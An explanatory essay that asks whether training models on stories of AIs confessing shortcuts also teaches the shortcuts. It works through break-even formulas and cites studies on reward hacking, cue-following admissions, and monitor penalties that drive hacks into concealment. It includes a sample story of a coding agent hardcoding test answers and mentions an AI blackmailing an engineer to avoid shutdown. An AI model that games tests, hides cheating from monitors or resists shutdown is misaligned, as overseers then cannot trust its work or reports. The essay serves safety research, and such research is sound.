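# Do stories of AIs confessing shortcuts teach the shortcuts?

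## What a confession story is and why it might backfire

A confession story is a short piece of fiction for training a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In it, an AI character takes a shortcut and then tells someone. Some developers, including Anthropic, already train models on fiction about AIs that behave well. Confession stories belong to that genre, but awkwardly, because the AI has to behave badly first. A developer might have a model write thousands of stories like this one:

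> Wren, a coding agent, had spent two hours on the date parser, and every version it wrote broke on leap years. The release was due at six. Wren opened the test file, copied the eleven dates the tests used, and wrote a function that returned the expected answer for each one. The tests passed, but any other date would have come out wrong. Before closing the ticket, Wren wrote to Dana, who ran the release. "The tests pass but the parser still doesn't work. I hardcoded the answers they check for. I couldn't fix the leap-year bug. Please don't ship this."

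Hardcoding means writing answers into a program instead of computing them. Wren's function is a shortcut, an action that makes a task look done, or earns its reward, without doing what someone asked for. It is also reward hacking, which is taking shortcuts that exploit a flaw in how a task is scored. The flaw here is that the tests check only eleven dates. The message to Dana is the disclosure.

A model that trains on thousands of confession stories might learn that "AIs like me take shortcuts", that "AIs like me disclose their shortcuts", or both. The developer wants only the disclosure, but the stories contain both, and a model could learn one without the other. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, give some reason to think so. They put a small model through the same training twenty times, rewarding it only for right answers to arithmetic puzzles.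 The twenty resulting models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of them, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. This suggests that how well a model does a task doesn't determine how candid it is about its failures, although these were honest failures and the training involved no stories.

### How a model learns from a story

Training starts with prediction. In pretraining, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the model gets the opening of some document (a book, a news article, a piece of code) and has to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher one. The quantity that training tries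 to make small, the loss, is

loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token, p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it, and the sum runs over every token in the text.

Training raises the probability of every token in the story, including those that describe the shortcut. After "looked for those eleven dates and", it makes "returned the eleven expected answers" more likely. It does the same for "the parser still doesn't work", and nothing in the formula marks which of the two the author approves of. In Wren's story, 67 words lead up to the shortcut and describe it, while 38 disclose it. The push is also stronger where the model found the next token unlikely, so a shortcut that the model did not expect from an AI character is reinforced more.

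After pretraining, a model will continue any text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers turn it into one in post-training, first by training it on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. Many developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, which is the natural place for confession stories.

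The usual method there is synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written texts that resemble ordinary pretraining documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train first on documents, then on chat transcripts, and then with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same order for coding models and describes how the documents were made. A model lists types of document that might mention a chosen fact, generates ideas for each type, and then writes the documents. In that case, the process produced 46,695 training documents.

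The order of training makes this worry more serious. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks comes last, so the model carries any inclination it picked up from the stories into a stage that may reward hardcoding the answers. That stage doesn't reward a confession like the message to Dana unless someone sets it up to do so.

Stories can also be formatted as chat. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on short fiction, uses training examples in which a user requests a story and the assistant replies with it. The loss covers only the assistant's message, but that message contains the whole story, so the model is still trained to predict every word describing a character's conduct.

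A developer can change this with loss masking, which leaves chosen words out of the sum above. The model still reads those words, and they still affect its predictions of later words, but it isn't trained to produce them. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on toxic Reddit comments and masked the sentences that a classifier flagged. The model recognised toxicity better, and wrote less of it, than a model trained on the same comments without masking.

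*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a confession. Its training examples open off topic, admit the error and then answer properly. The experimenters masked the off-topic opening so the model would learn only the recovery. Masking also works in midtraining. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks a single special marker throughout its documents and reports that this makes the model markedly safer than leaving the marker unmasked, though why the mask matters so much "remains poorly understood".

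Masking Wren's first paragraph would be easy and would keep the model from practicing how to narrate a shortcut. But the model would still learn that an AI took one, because the confession includes the sentence "I hardcoded the answers they check for", and the confession is the part the developer wants the model to learn.

### Why anyone would write the shortcut in

Confession stories include the shortcut because a story can't show an AI disclosing one it never took. A story where Wren gets stuck and says so is a good story about admitting failure, and for many purposes it may be the better one to write. But it doesn't show what to do once Wren has hardcoded the function and the tests are passing.

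Models do end up in that position. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test each. An agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the test, but the instructions forbade writing code to get past it. Of the agents working alone, 7% wrote such code anyway. When the experimenters added one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 (44%) did. That sentence is a mild nudge, and similar ones are probably common in real instructions.

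OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) starts from the problem that a model can take a shortcut and still produce output that looks correct. Punishing the shortcuts that a monitor catches can backfire. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) analyses a coding agent that loses its reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Less visible kinds of cheating rarely trigger the monitor, so the agent still gets rewarded for them and uses them more. Adding a reward for correctly reporting that a task cannot be solved gradually shifts the agent to reporting, provided the reward is large enough and someone checks a sample of the reports. In that case an honest report replaces the shortcut, whereas Wren's comes after one, but the argument for rewarding honesty is much the same.

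Developers also should not count on good stories to prevent every shortcut. Kutasov and colleagues, whose training documents include fiction about admirable AIs, say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. If a model will take some shortcuts anyway, it is very useful for developers to hear about them.

Developers can also train disclosure without stories. OpenAI had a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model follow its answer with a report on how well it had complied with its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty. Nothing the model admitted there could lower the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. The bad behaviour is the model's own, so nobody has to script it, which looks like a real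 advantage over stories. But the model writes its report in response to a system message, whereas Wren wrote to Dana without being asked.

Kutasov and colleagues use stories because narration can also show a character's reasons and inner state along with its actions, which a reward cannot do directly. Before giving a model any scored coding tasks, a developer could show it Wren deciding to write to Dana, and why. Whether this benefit outweighs the risk of also showing the shortcut is an empirical question.

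### Two hypotheses about what the model learns

The worry, which we can call the *copying hypothesis*, is that a model learns each act in a story more or less separately, the shortcut as well as the confession. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raised the same worry about mathematics. If a solution contains a wrong step followed by "oh I made a mistake" and the right step, a model that learns to predict the text might learn to write wrong steps. But in the paper's experiments, the model mostly wrote correct steps, even when about half the solution steps in the pretraining data had an error inserted before them and the errors were not masked.

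That is encouraging, but a slip in a synthetic arithmetic problem differs from Wren's function, and the difference probably matters. The slip has no benefit and the right step immediately follows it, whereas Wren's shortcut gets the tests to pass and Wren never finds the right answer.

Evidence about shortcuts themselves is more worrying. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, where the available hacks included hardcoding the expected outputs. The model learned to hack more quickly and reliably than one that had not read the documents, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 training steps. Jose and Stastny think this happened because the documents both taught the model about the hacks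 and presented them favourably. A confession story can hardly avoid teaching a model something about the shortcut, even if it doesn't present the shortcut favourably.

A related proposal, *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, lists the same danger among its drawbacks: such documents might make reward hacking more salient, so that it starts earlier and happens more often.

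The opposing *character hypothesis* is that the model learns what kind of character Wren is and treats the hardcoding as a single incident. It draws on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who hold that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a piece of training, they ask "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Plenty of existing text shows programmers cutting corners under a deadline, but probably far less shows them writing to the release manager a minute later to admit it. On this view, the model should learn Wren's honesty, because that is what distinguishes Wren from other characters who cut corners.

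If the copying hypothesis is right, a model that has read the stories should take more shortcuts, especially on tasks like Wren's, and reading more stories should increase them further. If the character hypothesis is right, the model should take shortcuts about as often as before, but disclosure should become more common, including in situations unrelated to code.

The cleanest way to distinguish copying from the character hypothesis may be to delete the second paragraph, which contains Wren's message to Dana, from every story and train another model on the rest. If models copy the shortcuts they read, both models should take roughly the same number, since the shortcut passages are identical. If the character hypothesis is right, the model trained on the cut stories should take more, because in those stories Wren cheats without telling Dana.

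The character hypothesis is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that hardcodes answers and then admits it is candid but still hardcodes answers. The effect depends on whether the model learns the shortcut as part of Wren's character or as a one-time lapse, and the persona selection model does not settle which. A mixture looks likelier than either pure case, with the model learning the whole routine, "when stuck, hardcode, then tell", so that both its shortcuts and its disclosures increase.

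Searches up to early December 2026 found no published experiment that trains a model on confession stories and then counts both shortcuts and confessions. *Story Imprinting* comes nearest, though its characters are people and none of them confesses. Its main result fits the idea of a learned routine fairly well. In 100 of 6,000 training stories, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite.

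The remaining evidence is more indirect. Researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make the behaviour more or less common. Ye and colleagues trained models on errors with their corrections, and OpenAI rewarded confessions directly. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting a bad behaviour during training and remove it when the model is used, so that the model learns less of the behaviour. This is relevant to confession stories because the instruction changes what a bad act implies about whoever commits it, and a story's narrator can do that too.

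## Deciding what would count as making things worse

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 coding tasks, and it takes 100 shortcuts and discloses 20 of them. After training on confession stories, the same model takes 200 shortcuts and discloses 40. Disclosures have doubled, but the model is only as candid as before, since it still discloses one shortcut in five, and undisclosed shortcuts have risen from 80 to 160.

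A natural test is whether the stories raise shortcuts more than disclosures. In this example, the answer depends on how the increase is measured. Shortcuts rose by 100 and disclosures by only 20, but both doubled, and the model's willingness to disclose didn't change. A model that takes more shortcuts will usually make more disclosures even if it has learned nothing about honesty, so a developer has to measure disclosures per shortcut.

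### The break-even point

Let *s* be the shortcut rate, the share of tasks on which the model takes a shortcut, and let *d* be the disclosure rate, the share of those shortcuts that it discloses. The undisclosed rate *u* is the share of all tasks that end in an undisclosed shortcut:

u = s(1 − d)

Write s₀ and d₀ for a model that never saw the stories, and s₁ and d₁ for an otherwise identical model that did. Undisclosed shortcuts become rarer only if s₁(1 − d₁) is less than s₀(1 − d₀), which rearranges to

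s₁/s₀ < (1 − d₀)/(1 − d₁)

The right-hand side is the largest factor by which shortcuts can grow before the number of undisclosed ones rises. If the stories raise disclosure from 20% to 60%, the limit is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the model could take almost twice as many shortcuts and still leave fewer undisclosed than before.

Comparing percentage points can give the wrong answer. Suppose the shortcut rate rises from 2% to 6% while disclosure rises from 50% to 80%. The undisclosed rate then rises from 1% to 1.2%, because shortcuts have tripled and the higher disclosure rate can offset at most a 2.5-fold increase (0.5/0.2). In percentage points, the change looks like an improvement because disclosure rose by 30 and shortcuts by only 4.

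The disclosure rate can also rise without the model becoming any more candid about the shortcuts it already took. Suppose the model that hid 80 shortcuts and disclosed 20 carries on as before, but also picks up Wren's whole routine on another 100 tasks, hardcoding the answers and then telling the user. It now discloses 120 of its 200 shortcuts, so its disclosure rate has tripled from 20% to 60%, but it still hides the original 80. This model is exactly at the break-even point, with twice the shortcuts and the same undisclosed rate, and every additional confession is about a shortcut it would not otherwise have taken.

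### What a disclosed shortcut still costs

If we measure only the undisclosed rate, that model is no worse than it was. That seems wrong, because Dana still has a parser that breaks on leap years, and someone has to find and remove the hardcoded function.

Suppose instead that a disclosed shortcut costs a fraction *k* of what an undisclosed one costs. The total cost is then proportional to

s[1 − (1 − k)d]

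and the break-even condition becomes

s₁/s₀ < [1 − (1 − k)d₀] / [1 − (1 − k)d₁]

The cost can also be written as ks + (1 − k)u, a weighted average of the shortcut rate and the undisclosed rate. If both rates rise, the stories have made things worse whatever *k* is, and if both fall, they have made things better. The value of *k* matters when the rates move in opposite directions. Confession stories that work as intended could easily cause this by increasing shortcuts overall while reducing undisclosed ones.

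For the model that picked up Wren's routine, the shortcut rate rose from 10% to 20%, while the rate of undisclosed shortcuts stayed at 8%. At k = 0, where disclosure removes all the harm of a shortcut, total harm stays at the equivalent of 8 undisclosed shortcuts per 100 tasks. At k = 0.3, it rises by about a third, from 8.6 to 11.6. At k = 1, where disclosure removes none of the harm, it doubles from 10 to 20.

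Even a small *k* limits how many extra shortcuts greater disclosure can offset. If *k* = 0.3, a model that goes from disclosing 20% of its shortcuts to disclosing all of them can take at most 2.9 times as many before the total harm rises. The limit is much tighter for a model that is already candid. Raising disclosure from 90% to 95% halves the share of shortcuts that stay hidden, so the model could take twice as many at *k* = 0, but only about 10% more at *k* = 0.3.

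The right value of *k* depends mostly on who reads the disclosure and what they can still do about it. If Dana sees Wren's message before six and holds the release, *k* is small. If an automated system ships any code that passes its tests and nobody opens the message until a customer complains, *k* is close to 1. It also depends on what the model would otherwise have done. If Wren couldn't fix the bug, the honest alternative was to say so and leave the parser broken, so the hardcoding adds only the work of removing it. If another hour would have fixed the bug, the shortcut also deprived Dana of a working parser.

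The value 0.3 is only an illustration. A developer should choose a value before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick one that makes the stories look good. The formula also counts all shortcuts equally, so a model that admits the trivial ones and hides the serious ones will look better than it should.

### A model trained to admit its shortcuts

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured both rates in a model they had trained to admit shortcuts. The training examples in their method, verbalization fine-tuning, pair a shortcut with an admission, though they aren't stories. The admission appears in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An overseer can read that reasoning, but it isn't a message to the user.

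The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the tasks were multiple-choice exam questions. The experimenters added a cue to each question that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or a snippet of data with an answer field filled in. The model takes the shortcut if it gives the cued answer instead of working out the right one, and it discloses the shortcut if its reasoning names the cue as a reason for the answer.

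A model can also choose the cued answer by chance. To rule that out, Turpin and colleagues asked each question twice, with the cue pointing to a different wrong answer each time, and counted the model as influenced only if it chose the cued answer both times.

That precaution matters most when shortcuts are rare. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), models with low hacking rates generally mentioned hacking less, possibly because some had never discovered the hack and only hit on it by chance. A model can't disclose a shortcut it doesn't know it took. Suppose a model takes four apparent shortcuts in 100 tasks. Two are accidents, and it discloses one of the two real ones, so its measured disclosure rate is 25%. If training raises the total to 20, with the same two accidents and half of the 18 real shortcuts disclosed, the measured rate rises to 45%. The model still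 discloses half of its real shortcuts, but under the break-even formula, the higher measured rate appears to partly offset the extra shortcuts.

Turpin and colleagues built the training set using two of their seven cues. One was a black square beside an option. For the other, they forced the model to start with a wrong answer and then asked it to reason without being swayed by that answer. When the model followed a cue without admitting it, they took its reasoning for the same question without the cue and had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, edit that reasoning as lightly as possible to admit being drawn by the cue and end on the wrong answer. Without this editing, Llama almost never admitted following a cue, so Claude wrote nearly all the admissions in the training set.

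These examples raise the same worry as Wren's story. But the set also included cases where the model had ignored the cue, paired with its ordinary reasoning, and about a tenth of the 3,352 examples had no cue. Both kinds may have helped keep the shortcut rate down, and a set made up entirely of confession stories would include neither.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, designed to make the problem worse. On 90% of the questions, the model was rewarded for giving the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The rest had no cue, and the model was rewarded for the right answer. It was never rewarded for admitting that it had used a cue. This stage used all seven cues, including the five left out of verbalization fine-tuning, and the results below are averages over those five.

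| Model | Shortcut rate | Disclosure rate | Undisclosed rate | Cost at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | about 10% | 8% | 9% | about 9 |
| After verbalization fine-tuning | about 10.5% (derived) | 43% | 6% | about 7 |
| Untreated, then reinforcement learning | about 99% | 11% | 88% | about 91 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | about 99% | 94% | 6% | about 34 |

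#### Before reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, the trade looks good. Disclosure rose from 8% to 43%, so the shortcut rate could have risen from 10% to about 16% without increasing undisclosed shortcuts. The shortcut rate implied by the other two averages is 6/0.57, or about 10.5%, so it hardly changed. Turpin and colleagues describe the increase in cue-following as slight.

The 10.5% is approximate. Rounding in the 6% alone would allow anything from 9.6% to 11.4%, and dividing one average by another adds more error, because the model may disclose more on the cues it follows most. Another comparison in the paper includes all three averages, for cues that reinforcement learning had not rewarded. The fine-tuned model followed 72% of those cues and disclosed 74% of the time. The formula predicts 19% undisclosed, but the reported figure is 15%. An error of that size in the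 10.5% would put the shortcut rate at about 13%, still below 16%. The fall in undisclosed shortcuts from 9% to 6% doesn't depend on this calculation.

The training therefore removed about three undisclosed shortcuts per 100 cued questions and added nearly four disclosed ones. On these figures, total damage would rise only if *k* exceeded about 0.8, meaning that a disclosed shortcut did almost as much damage as an undisclosed one. A slightly higher shortcut rate would lower that threshold.

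Neither the formula nor the table counts false admissions. When a cue had not changed its answer, the fine-tuned model correctly said nothing about it 97% of the time. But about 90 of every 100 answers fell into this group, so there were roughly three false admissions for every four or five true ones. An overseer who investigated every admission would find that more than a third were false. This hardly matters for answers to exam questions, but it could matter a lot if each admission delayed a software release.

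#### After reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model followed nearly all of the cues, up from about one in ten, and almost every cued answer was now wrong. Its undisclosed rate was still 6%, so that rate alone doesn't show the change. The penalty rose to nearly five times its earlier value at k = 0.3, and to more than nine times at k = 1.

The shortcut rate alone is just as misleading, because it makes the fine-tuned model look no better than the untreated one. Both followed about 99% of cues, but 88% of the untreated model's answers were undisclosed shortcuts, a much higher share than the fine-tuned model's. That difference matters a great deal if an overseer can discard the answers that admit a shortcut.

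The 94% disclosure rate also needs careful interpretation. Partway through reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model was fairly good at admitting influence when a cue had changed its answer and not otherwise, scoring 77% where chance is 50%. Its score later fell to 57% because it had begun to admit influence almost every time. That is the right policy when every answer is a shortcut, but in ordinary use an overseer learns very little from an admission that comes with nearly every answer. The admissions also got vaguer. Before reinforcement learning, many named both the cued answer and the one the reasoning favoured, but afterwards most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C."

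Turpin and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, training the model to ignore cues. This made the model less sensitive to them at first. But once reinforcement learning rewarded following the cues, the model followed nearly all of them and admitted it 1% of the time, so 99% of its answers were undisclosed shortcuts. A low shortcut rate before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence about the finished model. The disclosure habit lasted better, probably because the model could admit what it was doing and still get the full reward.

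The experiment cannot show whether learning to admit shortcuts made the model quicker to take them. Every version ended up following about 99% of the cues, so the final rates could hardly differ. The cues were also simple enough to exploit without any written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, where a model has to think a shortcut through, training it to write about reward hacking might lead it to hacks it would otherwise have missed. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents sped up hacking on coding problems, so this seems a serious possibility for stories like Wren's.

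### When shortcuts rise and disclosure falls

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The mistake pushed the rates in the directions a developer would least want. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it without writing about it.

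Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

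The disclosure rate fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the shortcut rate rose about as much as hack-like features did (26%), undisclosed shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). Since the shortcut rate and the undisclosed rate both rose, the run was worse at every value of *k*.

The 61% figure is the one most likely to mislead. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. By the same rough calculation, the number of disclosed hacks fell by only about 10%, so most of the drop in vocabulary may have come from the model writing less about each hack. Counting confession-like words after training on stories could mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that had picked up Wren's manner of speaking could use many more of them without disclosing a larger share of its shortcuts.

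Penalizing detected cheating can have different effects on different tasks. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?*, a penalty can bring back honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve, which lowers the shortcut rate. On tasks where it isn't confident, the system switches from open to concealed cheating whenever hiding reduces its reward by less than the penalty it avoids and still leaves it better off than honest work would, so the disclosure rate falls instead. If a task is impossible and cheating and hiding both take little effort, only near-certain detection deters concealment.

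This is theory about penalties, not stories. But Wren hardcodes the dates only after two hours of failing to fix the parser, so confession stories are mostly about harder tasks. A developer who pools easy and hard tasks could miss a change that occurs only in the hard ones, and would do better to calculate *s* and *d* separately for tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't.

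## Whether models copy the conduct of AIs they read about

The break-even formula is useful only with a rough idea of how much confession stories would raise the shortcut rate. Nobody has measured that, but several groups have trained models on documents about how AIs behave and then checked whether the models behaved the same way. The models mostly did, at least at first. It is much less clear how long the effect lasts or whether fiction is a good way to produce it.

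### Documents that describe reward hacking without showing it

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the shortcuts in a confession story, separate from the confession. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write documents consistent with each of two short lists of invented facts about Anthropic's model Claude. In the first list, Claude always reward hacks when it can, Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, and exploiting them is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the second, Claude never reward hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user intended earns the most reward. The documents discuss these claims in general terms, without showing Claude hacking anything.

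The pro-hacking documents totalled 149.9 million tokens and the anti-hacking documents 92.3 million. The first set is larger because Hu and colleagues gave it three extra facts linking the pursuit of reward to hacking. The imbalance probably matters little, since most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens. Both sets used reward-hacking terms about equally often, so vocabulary alone can't explain a difference between the resulting models.

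The test tasks were office jobs worded to tempt the model a little. One asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and the model counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. Before answering, the model reasoned in a scratchpad that it was told was hidden from oversight. A classifier then checked the scratchpad for reasoning about how to maximize reward. The results for the two most capable models, XL and a version of Claude Haiku, were as follows.

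| Model and measure | No documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

So reading that AIs like it reward hack can make a model nearly twice as prone to reward hacking. But the pro-hacking documents didn't increase reward hacking in a model labelled L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The anti-hacking documents also failed to reduce it in the small S model, perhaps because 10–15% of that model's answers were off topic.

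The measure is also loose, because some of the criteria, such as whether a description used pretentious language, could flag a model that was only writing badly. The test closest to Wren's situation used simple Python problems. The model could see the code that would grade its answer, including comments explaining that a submission could overwrite the test function. Haiku tried to overwrite it in 0.09% of cases after the pro-hacking documents, compared with 0.02% without documents and 0.01% after the anti-hacking ones. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. The direction is the same as before, but the rates are so low that they are very weak evidence of how much a coding agent's shortcut rate would change.

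Still, the XL figures give a rough pessimistic case. Suppose confession stories multiplied the shortcut rate by 1.9, as the pro-hacking documents did. A model that initially disclosed 20% of its shortcuts would then have to disclose about 59% to keep the rate of undisclosed shortcuts from rising. At *k* = 0.3, it would have to disclose about 79% to keep the total harm from rising. Before reinforcement learning, Turpin and colleagues' fine-tuning raised disclosure to 43%. Stories that raised it to the same level would fall short of both thresholds.

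#### Why the anti-hacking documents matter too

The anti-hacking documents reduced reward hacking, but they made the XL model reason about reward more than four times as often. Hu and colleagues checked the transcripts and think the increase is real. They attribute it to some of the documents, which defended good behaviour by arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. That argument is suited to an AI that wants reward, and the model apparently learned this motive along with the conclusion that it should follow the user's intent.

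Well-meant stories can do the same. Wren's story is meant to teach candour, but it also shows an agent stuck on a bug opening the test file, as a matter of course, to see which dates the tests use. A model could easily learn that this is a normal step in debugging, and nothing in the message to Dana suggests otherwise. The effect may be small. In Haiku, the anti-hacking documents raised reward-seeking reasoning only from 0.1% to 0.3%, and actual hacking fell in both models. But a developer who counts only shortcuts could miss a change in the model's reasoning about its tasks.

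It's also unclear whether the pro-hacking models were imitating anyone. The invented facts covered what earns reward as well as Claude's habits, so a model optimising for its score might have changed its behaviour because it had learned that hacking earns reward. Researchers at OpenAI test for this effect by fine-tuning two copies of a model on matched documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then measuring how far each copy's behaviour follows the implied preference. Confession stories also contain information about what earns reward. In Wren's story, hardcoded answers pass the tests, and Dana would not have known about them without the message.

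Training on the synthetic documents also made the models somewhat worse at programming, which may explain some extra shortcuts. A model that fails more often is in Wren's position more often, and might take more shortcuts without having learned anything about them from the documents. This can't fully explain the results, because hacking fell after training on the anti-hacking documents, but it could easily distort a test of confession stories.

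### Stories about AIs that behave well

The best evidence for using fiction comes from Kutasov and colleagues. In their main test scenario, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and the agent has the means to blackmail him. They think the model treats this as the opening of a dramatic story and acts on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories, many of them science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, training the model on stories about better-behaved AIs should give it better examples to draw on.

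They trained on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, together with stories about AIs acting in line with it. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. To see what the fiction contributed, they also compared document sets with and without about 12,000 stories, roughly 30 million tokens. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. (The 19% already includes the benefit of stories, so the two results shouldn't be multiplied together.)

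None of these stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations with users. This supports the character hypothesis, because a model that learned only separate acts from its reading would have been unlikely to stop blackmailing engineers after reading about an AI that stays calm with a rude customer.

Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories caused the effect. They wrote many of them to show good psychological health, with characters who set boundaries and handle self-criticism well, but they say that any stories portraying AIs as kind and ethical might have been enough. The difference matters for Wren. A confession story could show plenty of calm self-criticism, which would help if that is what the model learns from. But if the model responds to the AI's general goodness, an AI that has just faked a parser is a worse example than one that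 hasn't. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that these methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack when training encourages it. That warning applies here because their main result is about blackmail, which the later training was unlikely to reward.

They also tried to avoid stories like Wren's. Their instructions for one large set of documents ruled out any examples of models acting against the constitution, "because they could learn that this is how they behave". This was a precaution, and they report no comparison with documents in which an AI slips up. The strongest published case for training on stories about AIs therefore comes from people who deliberately left out the disputed part of a confession story, the shortcut itself.

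#### Why other fiction did less

Other researchers have found fiction much less effective. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the documents about AIs in the training data. They then gave the models thousands of multiple-choice questions in which an AI could act well or badly, for example by deceiving its overseers to preserve its own goals. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad act 45% of the time. Adding documents about AIs acting well in such situations, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered this to 9%. Adding documents about AIs acting badly raised it from 45% to 51%.

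Those documents followed the same scenarios as the questions. On a second set of questions, which had no matching documents, the good documents still cut bad choices from 40% to 6%, but the bad documents made no difference. This suggests that good examples carry over to new scenarios more than bad ones do, although the timing of the documents complicates that conclusion.

Tice and colleagues also tested general fiction by having public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gained an AI companion. These 5,219 texts had far less effect than the focused documents, even though they totaled about 880 million tokens. Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons. The main one may be that the focused documents resembled the test questions. Fiction also spends many of its words on scenery, plot and other characters. And a small model may not be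 able to generalize from a loyal companion on a raft to an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

If the problem is mostly dilution, confession stories should avoid it. The rewritten novels averaged nearly 170,000 tokens, while the stories of Kutasov and colleagues averaged about 2,500. The example about Wren is barely a hundred words long and describes little except Wren's conduct, so it is closer to one of the focused documents than to a novel. But being brief and focused should also strengthen whatever the model learns from the part about the shortcut.

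The focused documents often describe an AI that considers the bad act, rejects it and explains why, which comes close to a confession story. Models that read them behaved far better than a model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, which still chose badly 31% of the time. So mentioning a bad act doesn't have to teach it, and may even improve behavior. The AI in those documents never commits the act, though. The experiment therefore gives much more support to a story in which Wren opens the test file, thinks about copying the dates and closes it again than to one in which Wren copies them. But the first story leaves out the situation the confession story is meant to cover, in which an agent has already cheated.

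### How much survives later training

Confession stories affect the finished model only to the extent that their effect survives post-training. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding their documents at different times, then giving every model the same post-training on example conversations and preferences between answers. The percentages below are the shares of questions on which the model chose the bad act.

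| When the documents came | Bad-AI documents, before post-training | Bad-AI documents, after | Good-AI documents, before post-training | Good-AI documents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| Last 1% of training | 74% | 46% | 1% | 15% |

Documents added late in training had larger immediate effects than documents spread throughout it, even though models trained the second way saw about ten times as many. Models that read about misbehaving AIs throughout training behaved better after post-training than the model that had read no such documents, perhaps because post-training can correct conduct more easily when the model already knows it well. Models that read similar documents late in training behaved worse. Midtraining, where confession stories would probably go, is one of the two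 placements where the harm lasted through post-training, so a developer can't assume that post-training will remove the shortcut and keep the candour.

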